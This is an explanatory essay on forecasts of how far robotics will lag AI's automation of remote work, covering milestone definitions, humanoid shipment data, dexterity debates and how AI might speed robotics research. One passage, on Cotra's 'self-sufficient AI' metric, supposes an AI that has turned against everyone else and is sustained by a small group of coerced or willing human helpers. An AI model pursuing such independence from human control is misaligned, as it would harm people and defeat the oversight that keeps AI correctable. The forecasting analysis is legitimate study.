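# How long will physical automation lag behind cognitive automation? Forecasts and their political meaning

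## What the gap is and where it starts and ends

Cognitive automation means AI doing work that a person could do remotely on a computer, such as writing software, answering customers or drafting contracts. Physical automation means machines doing work that now requires a person to be physically present, such as wiring a house or unloading a lorry. AI is automating remote work faster than robots are automating manual work, and forecasters disagree about how long this lag will last. Some expect it to end within a few years, because AI will greatly speed up robotics research and robots will quickly build more robots. Others expect it to last decades. The length of the lag matters for politics as well as wages, because people can withhold work that no machine can do.

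The lag is visible in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The prospectus does not define a contribution, and no outsider has verified the internal records behind the figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's figure for April was 75% of new code, subject to its engineers' approval.

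Humanoid robots are used mostly for performances and research. More than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and over 60% of them went to entertainment, data production and research. Manufacturing took 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower total of about 19,100 and puts "industrial and commercial applications" above 70%, without defining either word. "Commercial" could include robots rented out to perform at shop openings, so the two breakdowns by use may be closer than they look. For 2025, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Denain and Rivière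 (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, judge that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

This contrast slightly overstates the gap, because code is the remote work at which AI is strongest and humanoids are among the least mature robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories also installed about 570,000 new robotic arms in 2025, and those do pay for themselves. But Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such arms were held back for half a century because they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. The forecasts instead concern general-purpose robots, which can take on most manual tasks without engineers redesigning them for each one.

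### Why forecasters expected physical work to lag

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get a computer to adult level at draughts or intelligence tests than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing, grasping and balancing over hundreds of millions of years, and that people do these things without noticing how much computation they take. In his account, abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because humans are not especially good at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

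The paradox predicts that physical automation will come later, but not how much later. Estimating that requires more specific reasons, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry might grow, gives several. Cognitive tasks in the most important domains, especially AI research, are less varied than physical tasks. They also leave behind documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings that a model can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Finally, virtual work avoids much real-world friction.

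The data problem has produced some unusual businesses. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a San Francisco start-up that covers workers in sensors and records their day, and a Chinese manufacturer whose "data factory" includes a mock convenience store where people steer robots by remote control. Simulation is faster and far cheaper, but a robot trained mainly in simulation tends to repeat its routine without adjusting to its surroundings, and falls over when it meets a kerb that the simulation lacked. Friction becomes a problem once the robot has learned its task, because doing the task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once. One company wants the wires in its robots to survive 20 million bends.

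There is already disagreement about how much these reasons explain. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that the general methods behind language and vision models also work for robotic manipulation. If so, part of the lag came from limits in AI's intelligence and will shrink as AI improves. The part that comes from motors, hands and worn-out elbow joints will not shrink as readily.

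### Where the gap starts

The gap is the time between a milestone of cognitive automation and a milestone of physical automation. Both milestones have to be stated, but forecasters often leave one vague.

The earliest plausible start of the gap is the automation of AI research, since AI could then speed up most other research, including robotics. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that 25% is arbitrary, and adds a scale that does not depend on it. At "adequacy", AIs can make some progress without humans, however painfully. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy",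 removing the humans would speed up the work. Full automation on the 25% test lies somewhat beyond parity.

In 2026, Cotra doubted that AI research had reached even adequacy, although she said she would not be shocked to learn that it had. Her doubt is compatible with Anthropic's model writing nine-tenths of the company's code, because the company's agents still depend on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and without people they would be left waiting.

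The more usual starting point for the gap is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all remote work at a competitive cost. This is close to Binder's usage. Other definitions would change the gap. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which does not exclude manual work. Read literally, that definition might require some physical automation before AGI, and the gap would then be shorter only because of how AGI was defined.

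Even the narrower definition is ambiguous, because operating a robot from a distance is itself remote work. Binder uses this point to argue that remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning, real-time control and physical prediction, so an AI that could do all of them could also run a machine with suitable arms and sensors. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under competent control can do skilled work. If he is right, AGI would arrive with most of the intelligence robots need, and the remaining work would mostly be building the hardware. Forecasters who leave teleoperation out of "remote work" without saying so are using a definition of AGI that would be met earlier, which makes the gap longer.

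The latest point from which to measure the gap is when office work has actually been automated across the economy. A model may be able to do a job for years before firms use it for that job. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* separates four stages: the capability of the models, the products built on them, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of organisations. In software, the most advanced case, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) followed 718 firms through 300 million recorded work events and compared them as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was review, because people took longer to check the code and sent more of it back.

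The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such delays to persist. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* he argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra, however, doubts in Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Both could be right, since AI companies differ from typical offices. If so, payroll departments may be automated years after AI research, and a forecaster has to choose which of the two marks the start of the gap.

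### Where the gap ends

The earliest point that could count as the end of the gap is when someone builds one capable general-purpose robot. That robot would replace hardly any workers, but it would show that the research had succeeded, even if it cost a million dollars and broke down every week.

A stricter definition ends the gap only when many robots are at work, say 100 million. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. The world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. At that rate, 100 million would take more than six thousand years, so a forecast of this milestone depends almost entirely on how fast production grows. The number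 of robots also doesn't measure how much work they do. Forethought assumes, in a deliberately simplified calculation, that one robot does the work of six people because it works day and night at the pace of a productive worker. On that assumption, 100 million robots would match 600 million workers, or 300 million if the robots spent half their time being repaired.

The broadest endpoint for the gap is the automation of all physical labour. It may never be reached, even if the technology allows it, because people may want humans to keep some jobs, such as babysitting and singing, which Binder mentions. His argument requires automating only construction, machining, assembly and the rest of industry, so that machines can make more machines. That could happen decades before all physical labour is automated.

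Cotra draws the line differently, at "self-sufficient AI". She means a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that keeps them going: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died. To do that, they would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and find new sources of energy and materials when the old ones ran short.

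The definition of self-sufficient AI counts deployment as well as ability. If AI could run the power stations but humans still do, the milestone has not been reached, because a sudden plague might leave the AIs without power. Cotra prefers to count deployment because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can. The definition does not strictly require conventional robots. She thinks very capable AI might become self-sufficient through small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, though Lee is much more doubtful about this route. Self-sufficiency does not require AI to do jobs such as babysitting, so it could come before the automation of all physical labour. But it does require AI to run every part of its own supply chain, so it could also come long after 100 million robots are at work.

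Cotra regards it as a late milestone and proposes a weaker one that comes in degrees: how many humans an AI population of a given size still needs to sustain it, and whether they must be experts or could be anyone wearing a head camera and following an AI's instructions through an earpiece. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. She wants researchers to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls to a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000. Once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to sustain an AI that had turned against everyone else.

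Lee accepts the concept but doubts that the number would fall so low, because the remaining tasks are scattered. If robots at a mine in Chile cannot do 1% of the work, somebody has to be there to do it, and the same is true of telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging camps everywhere. He does agree that a society run by AI, with people carrying out its instructions, would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost.

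How a forecaster treats this AI-directed human labour depends on what they want the gap to measure. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output very roughly tenfold before robots take over, through better-instructed workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving into manual jobs. A forecaster interested in how much the economy can produce might say the important change had then happened, but one interested in whether rulers still need workers would disagree, because the workers could still refuse to work.

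### The same beliefs, a gap of 3 years or 30

Suppose that a forecaster holds the following beliefs, all of them invented for the example. AI research is fully automated in 2029, AGI arrives in 2031, and AI does most office work across the economy by 2036. The first capable general-purpose robot appears in 2034. One hundred million robots are at work in 2044, AI is self-sufficient in 2050, and machines do all physical labour by 2059. Subtracting each start from each end gives these gaps, in years:

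| Start | First capable robot (2034) | 100 million robots (2044) | Self-sufficient AI (2050) | All physical labour (2059) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automated (2029) | 5 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| AGI (2031) | 3 | 13 | 19 | 28 |
| Office work automated (2036) | −2 | 8 | 14 | 23 |

The forecaster can report a gap of 3 years or 30 with the same beliefs, depending on how the start and end are defined. The gap can even be negative, because in this example the first capable robot arrives while many offices are still working out how to use their AI. Cotra writes that when a milestone seems only a few years off, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A forecast of the gap is exposed to this problem twice, because it depends on the definitions of two milestones.

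### A date is not a gap

Most published forecasts give dates. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and Lee's median is fifty years, but you can't work out from either forecast how long physical automation will lag behind cognitive automation. Someone who expected AGI in 45 years could share Lee's median and expect a gap of five years.

The gap is G = P − C, where C is the date of the cognitive milestone and P is the date of the physical one. The gap can be less uncertain than either date, because whatever delays one milestone may also delay the other. If C and P each have a standard deviation of eight years, the standard deviation of G is about eleven years when they are independent, but under four when their correlation is 0.9. Binder's view resembles the second case, since he says that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 but treats a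 few years of diffusion afterwards as a rounding error. It is equally coherent to be sure of AGI by 2030 and have no idea whether robots will need five more years or forty.

The date of AGI also affects the gap directly. A later AGI tends to mean a shorter gap, because robotics does not stand still while it waits. Let R be the years of research that human engineers would need, at their present pace, to produce a capable general-purpose robot. Let AGI arrive A years from now and multiply the pace of research by s. If A is less than R, the research still to do when AGI arrives is R − A, and the time it takes is

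G = (R − A) / s.

This example uses invented values of 20 years for R and 4 for s. If AGI arrives in 4 years, the remaining 16 years of work get done in 4. If it arrives in 12 years, the remaining 8 years of work get done in 2. The later AGI shortens the gap but ends it later, because the robot arrives after 14 years instead of 8. If AGI takes longer than 20 years, the robot comes first.

Growth in production has the same effect. Robot factories, parts suppliers and repair shops can grow for ordinary commercial reasons before AGI, so that more of them are in place when it arrives. Similarly, Cotra expects that if the abilities needed for self-sufficiency take several more years to develop, earlier AI systems will have automated much of the AI industry's production chain by then, and the newest systems will fit into it quickly.

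This is only a tendency, because the formula holds R fixed and AGI might be late for reasons that also make R larger. If researchers struggle for twenty years to build AI that learns new tasks from little data, robots will probably have the same weakness. Binder observes that general AI methods are pulling robotics forward, which implies that robotics would slow if those methods stalled. The gap is much more certain to shrink if AGI is late because of a shortage of chips or money while robotics keeps improving.

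### What has to be estimated

Once its start and end are fixed, the gap consists of three periods. Research time runs from the chosen start until a robot exists that can do the work. Production time is how long industry then needs to make enough of these robots. Denain and Rivière isolate it by supposing that robots' abilities suddenly improve a great deal and asking how fast factories could then build them. Deployment delay is the time between having the robots and having them do the job without people, while owners find the money, regulators give permission and engineers deal with the remaining tasks.

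The three overlap, so adding them up overstates the gap. Firms can build factories before the design is finished, and early robots can start work while later ones are still being made. Which of the three count depends on where the gap is taken to end. Producing the first capable robot takes only research time, while putting 100 million robots to work takes a good deal of all three. AI that speeds up robotics research directly shortens research time, but it does less to shorten the wait for a factory permit.

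Deployment delay is the easiest of them to forget, because it can be long even when nothing is obviously wrong. Lee visited a university in Virginia where Starship's sidewalk robots, which were boxes on wheels, delivered lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, and Lee could not say exactly why.

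## Judging how far robots are from general physical work

Robots have come much further in moving around than in handling objects. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids beat human running records, including Usain Bolt's sprint record (Ibrahim and Chan, *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans*, 2026). They also had less human help than the year before. *Faster, higher, stronger* (Gunz, 2026), a commentary for investors, notes that the organisers had restricted remote control and banned it in some events.

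A robot's skill at running is a poor guide to its skill at manual work, because robots can practise running in simulation. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains that simulators work well for walking, flying and even backflips but are notoriously unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and friction depends on surface details too small to measure.

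### What robots do unaided in late 2026

Much of the recent evidence on how well robots handle objects comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose AI models control other companies' robots. The company has a financial incentive to report good results. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that it was negotiating in October to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. The results below are claims by the company or its customers, and outsiders have mostly not checked them.

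Some of Physical Intelligence's models already do useful work. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) reported that robots built by its partner Ultra had packed online orders in a customer's warehouse for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of working time, people took over remotely for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Robots from another partner, Weave, fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Once Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's general training, the specialists intervened half as often. Engineers had trained both companies' robots for exactly these jobs, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would do unfamiliar ones.

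*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a newer Physical Intelligence model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. The model followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away and cleaning up spills, with an overall success rate that the paper describes as high. It also folded T-shirts on a heavy two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* puts the folding success rate at 80%, which the company says matches experienced human operators' first attempts with the same robot.

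In those tests the room or the robot was new, but the model had been trained on similar tasks. It did much worse when the task was unfamiliar. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 5% of attempts to use an air fryer without instructions and in 95% when people guided it. Even this task was only partly new, because the training data contained two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and others in which a different robot arm opened the drawer and put a bottle inside. The Decoder considers these recordings very close to the test, while the company calls them quite different. Training data this large make it hard to settle how new a task is.

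Long tasks show the same pattern. The model can take out the rubbish after a single command, which it had been trained to do, but a person has to talk it through toasting a bagel step by step. Engineers can then train the model on those spoken instructions so that it generates them itself next time.

By October the uses had become more varied. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. After four days of training and testing, a start-up called Almond got its robot to smooth the rough edges off parts used in its own assembly. Physical Intelligence published videos of these jobs but no success rates.

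Humanoids had narrower jobs, at least in late 2025. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* lists Agility's Digit carrying warehouse crates, Figure's robots working on assembly lines, and UBTECH's Walker S2 moving loads and swapping its own battery. Unitree's robots could squat to pick things up and carry them, but were used mostly for research and demonstrations. *'The question is really just how long it will take'* (O'Brien, 2025) reports plenty of scepticism at an industry summit that December, even among people building the machines.

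### How a robot learns a task

The usual method starts with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by moving a second copy of its arm or using a virtual-reality headset. The robot records its camera images and motor movements. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes people repeating a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the operator's movements from the images.

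Such a network is called a vision-language-action model, because it takes in images and a written instruction and puts out movements. Training adjusts it to maximise the average, over all the recordings, of

log π(a | o, c)

where o is what the robot has just observed, c is the instruction and any other context, a is the next short stretch of movement, and π is the probability that the model gives to that movement. In other words, the model learns to find the recorded movement unsurprising.

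Ai and colleagues built π0.7 on top of a Google model with 4 billion parameters, already trained on images and text. That training gives it some ability to recognize a teapot, so the robot data only has to cover how to pick one up. A smaller network generates the motion in batches of 50 steps, which last one second on most of their robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then the model generates a new batch from fresh images.

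A robot trained only by imitation copies its operator's clumsiness. Reinforcement learning overcomes this by letting the robot try the task itself and training it towards the attempts that went well. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence used this method to train specialised versions of an earlier model, which were faster and more successful at particular tasks. π0.7 then learned from recordings of those versions, along with many failed attempts. To stop it imitating the failures, people labelled the recordings for quality and mistakes, and the system logged how long each attempt took. In use, the robot is asked for top quality, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. Performance fell on every task in the comparison when the researchers removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts from training.

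Customers go through much the same cycle for each new job. They record demonstrations, train the model, watch where it fails, and record more demonstrations of the parts it got wrong.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks this method will not produce skilled hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he starts from the economic case for humanoids, which his opponents accept. The case is that humanoids could step into any manual job without anyone changing how the job is done, which requires them to handle objects about as well as people do.

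People do this largely by touch. The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure and movement, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect gentle indentation of the skin, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add a sense of force. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

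Brooks argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture these signals in a form that a person could understand at another time and place, through telephones, cameras and writing. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. Figure and Tesla have said that they will train humanoids on video of people doing manual tasks. Such video doesn't record the forces involved, so if skill depends on them, more video will not supply what is missing. Brooks also suspects that the models are learning the wrong thing, because they map sensor readings directly to actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

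Robots may not need touch, even if he is right that people rely on it. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match. Binder adds that people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Other people farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and provide almost no sense of touch.

These cases are weaker evidence for robots than they seem. The woman could still feel the rest of her hand and the force in her muscles, and a cable passes some of the load back to the wearer's shoulder. The people's brains also had a lifetime of practice at handling things. The cases still show that a good enough controller can make up for a poor hand. Binder's argument depends on this because he asks what robots could do after AGI arrives, whereas Brooks asks what companies will get from the training they are paying for now.

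### The Humanoid Olympic Games

Holson's games test how well sceptics' expectations have held up. In September 2025 he published fifteen household tasks that he thought robots could not do with the methods of the day, grouped into five events with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. Those methods gave the robot no sense of touch and little control over individual fingers, and he guessed that they were accurate to only 1 to 3 centimetres. He therefore chose tasks that seemed to need more touch, finger control or precision, such as spreading peanut butter, using a key and peeling an orange. Brooks, who works with him at Robust.AI, cited the list as a sample of what any eight-year-old can do and robot hands cannot.

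Robots completed most of the list within about three months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported gold-medal tasks in three events and silver in the other two, including going through a self-closing door, turning a key and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks took under nine hours of new data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 of the 15 tasks as done, and Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. He had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require force sensors, but a camera near the fingers shows how much the gripper's rubber or the bread under the knife deforms, and the model can infer the force from that.

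This is evidence against the claim that vision can't be enough, at least for these tasks, but weaker evidence that robots have become dexterous. The average success rate was 52%, and at that rate a robot attempting five such chores in a row would complete all five about 4% of the time. Physical Intelligence did not say how many attempts the average was based on, and a small number would leave the true rate uncertain. Five successes in ten attempts at a task, for example, would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Some tasks were also easier than Holson's versions. He wanted someone to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's hand, so that it had to find and align the right one without putting them down, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table.

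Two gold tasks were physically impossible for the robot. Its gripper was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool that the rules forbade. Holson had guessed that the dress shirt task was 3 to 10 years away, partly because a strong, skilful hand that fits in a sleeve is hard to build, and this result does not contradict that guess.

Brooks had also warned that anyone could think of another fifteen or thirty tasks that have little in common with the first. Holson has since published a harder set, and no robot had completed any of it when Binder wrote. A robot can also win a medal with a single success on video, and Holson says it can still fail if someone changes the table, the lighting or the sock.

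### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts it will happen soon because there is far less data for training robots than for training vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

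He doesn't show how he converts text into time, but a rough version is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a person reads 250 words a minute, or about 333 tokens. Then

15 trillion ÷ 333 ≈ 45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years

of reading without sleep.

The calculation is sound, but the 100,000-year wait assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the amount collected each year doubled, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. If it grew tenfold each year, the total would pass that mark in the sixth. A fleet of 20,000 robots recording for eight hours a day would gather about 6,700 years of data annually and reach 100,000 years in 15 years. Goldberg himself proposes a similar approach, in which companies use conventional engineering to make robots good enough at one task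 to justify their cost, then learn from the data the robots produce. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 robot-years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels.

The comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do. A child is a partial counterexample, because Goldberg measures data in time and a four-year-old has only four years of it. A system that learned as efficiently as a child would have almost no data gap, though the child also benefits from touch and from whatever evolution has built in. If what matters is the volume of data, the child supports Goldberg instead. Scientific American quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through the eyes than the biggest language models have in training.

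Current models are somewhere between these cases. When Physical Intelligence trained a general vision-language model on Holson's tasks without first training it on a large body of robot data, the model succeeded at none of them. With that earlier training, under nine hours of recordings per task was usually enough. At nine hours a task, one year of data would cover about a thousand tasks, although only at the 52% level and in familiar surroundings. Holson thinks each further step towards working anywhere takes about ten times more data. Five such steps would increase the data needed from one year of recordings to 100,000 years, so his experience and Goldberg's calculation may roughly agree.

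Data that is easier to collect would change this. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands, but Goldberg thinks researchers are nowhere near recovering exact finger movements from flat images. Physical Intelligence is more optimistic and reports that its models get better at learning from human video as they grow. Alongside Goldberg's article, researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarised a heated debate among roboticists over whether the field should rely on more data or on conventional engineering, according to The Robot Report.

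### Brains or bodies

Better AI can quickly help robots that lack good control, but not those that lack good bodies. Teleoperation helps to tell which a robot lacks. If a robot can do a task only when a person steers it, its body must be adequate for that task, and it lacks good control.

Binder relies heavily on this test. Remote operators have used 1X's humanoid, NEO, to load a dishwasher, fold laundry and cook a steak dinner. Recordings made for training robots show simple grippers doing a wide range of light household and tabletop work. He treats these results as a minimum for what robot bodies can do, because the operators' controls are clumsy and give them little feedback. Manufacturers have also had little reason to improve the bodies, since nobody could use a better one without software to run it.

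But the recordings contain few examples of robots using tools or working with much force. Nothing in the NEO videos is heavy, and a staged video can't show how often the machine breaks down. Brooks notes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close. All the robots in the π0.7 tests have such grippers, and better AI would not have got one of these grippers into a shirt sleeve.

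How much this matters depends on what the robots are for. Brooks judges humanoids against the promise that they can do any human job as it is done now. Binder asks whether machines could run the industries that make more machines, where engineers can change the jobs to suit the robots. For example, they can bolt a screwdriver to a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip one.

To see how much of the work needs hands, Binder used American data on purchases between industries to estimate which industries would make up an economy devoted to making machines. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers would expand, while consumer goods and most services would almost disappear. He then broke the occupations this economy would need into activities using O*NET, a US database of what each job involves. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and classified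 it by what a machine would need to take it over.

More than half of the work either becomes unnecessary or could be done remotely, such as paperwork and coordination. Another 6% is operating vehicles and machines, where an AI with suitable sensors could replace the driver, and 8% is inspecting and measuring. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. Binder divides that third by where it happens:

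| Kind of manual work | Share of manual work | Share of all work in this economy |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 50% | about 16% |
| Outdoor and other field work | 32% | about 11% |
| Maintenance and repair | 18% | about 6% |

Factories are the easiest to automate, because engineers control the surroundings and can redesign the product. Field work takes place in mud and weather, but much of it is coarse and already mechanised. Maintenance is the hardest, since breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped spaces. Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few percent of tasks even with AGI controlling them. His examples are threading cables, which never take the same shape twice, and working by feel on hidden connectors.

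The count is useful because it shows how little of heavy industry depends on fine finger work, but it doesn't show that robots can do the rest. Binder says that a rigorous study would grade each construction task, from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he has not done this. He found maintenance too varied to check case by case, so his judgement that robots could do most of it rests on his reading of demonstrations and on the general capabilities of machines. He weights tasks by people rather than hours, so a task that workers do rarely may count for too much. The 33% also applies only to an economy stripped down to making machines, not to hospitals, kitchens or care homes.

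### How often a robot may fail

A robot that can do a task may still fail too often to be worth having. It is hard to judge from percentages how reliable a robot needs to be, partly because "99%" can mean either that a robot is working 99% of the time or that 99% of its attempts succeed. The table uses a 30-day month of continuous operation, or 720 hours. The last column is based on a robot that starts an attempt every 30 seconds when it is running and stops for ten minutes after each failure while someone clears up.

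| Figure | Time lost per month if it is the share of time working | Time lost per month if it is the share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 26 hours | 301 hours |
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 120 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 14 hours |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 hours |

A robot that succeeds 99 times out of 100 would therefore be idle for a sixth of the month. Robots that depend on each other do worse. In a line of twenty machines where each works 99% of the time and any one can stop the rest, the line runs only about 82% of the time. If each machine works 99.99% of the time, the line runs 99.8% of the time.

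How reliable a robot has to be depends on how serious its mistakes are. Ambi's sorting machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. Goldberg's figures imply that they handle roughly 500 parcels an hour, so if "a few" means three, they succeed about 99.4% of the time, which is good enough to sell. A dropped parcel usually just needs picking up, and a remote worker can help. The same failure rate would be intolerable in a machine that wires houses. Binder argues that a factory process that works 99.9% of the time is fine if the AI detects and handles the exceptions. Handling exceptions this way would shorten the ten-minute stops, but the robot would have to recover from mistakes it has never encountered, and current models are weakest in unfamiliar situations.

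Holson names reliability and safety as the biggest remaining obstacles. Convincing demonstrations in his games came much sooner than he had expected, so he cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He still expects it to take a long time to get from a laboratory video to a product people can buy, as it did with self-driving cars.

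## Estimating how much AI speeds up robotics research

The best argument for a short gap is that AGI would leave little robotics research to do. Binder defends a version of it, which has four steps:

1. AGI can do nearly all remote work, by definition.
2. Remote work includes controlling things in real time and learning to use unfamiliar tools.
3. An AI with these skills could therefore learn to operate robots.
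4. Good enough robot bodies exist already or need only ordinary engineering, so little separate research remains.

Defining AGI as AI that can do "nearly all" remote work might leave out the ability to control machines. Few remote workers control anything that moves, so an AI could do 95% of remote jobs cheaply and still be unable to fly a drone. Binder avoids this problem by assuming that AGI can do every remote job.

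His examples of demanding remote work, mechanical engineering and animation, require a good understanding of space and movement but not fast reactions. An animator can spend a morning on two seconds of movement, while a robot has a fraction of a second to catch a slipping glass. Learning unfamiliar tools and controlling things in real time are therefore separate skills, and AI is much better at the first.

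### Learning to use an unfamiliar robot

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of four employees one day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots, and only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

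Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and the team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. That team was faster at some other tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. Two teams on one day is a tiny sample, and the volunteers normally used Claude every day, so losing it probably slowed them down more than it would slow most people.

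Claude could not do these tasks alone at the time, but less than a year later it could do most of them. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved each command and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that had not.

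This comparison exaggerates how much AI would speed up professional robotics research, because the humans were beginners. But Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills, which supports Binder's view that general progress in AI carries over to robots.

Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. After some practice, the human volunteers had done this with a handheld controller by watching where the ball went and correcting their next move. Ilie and colleagues add that none of their tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of controlling a robot.

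### Slow models and fast controllers

Large models also take too long to decide on each movement. In *SEAR*, a Luma AI study, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models a two-armed robot and five tasks, such as standing a cup upright and arranging letters to spell a word. For each task, a model had up to 12 hours to practise on the robot and write a control program. The program then ran without the model in ten scenes that a person had set up. In a separate test with five scenes per task, the model chose the robot's movements as it went.

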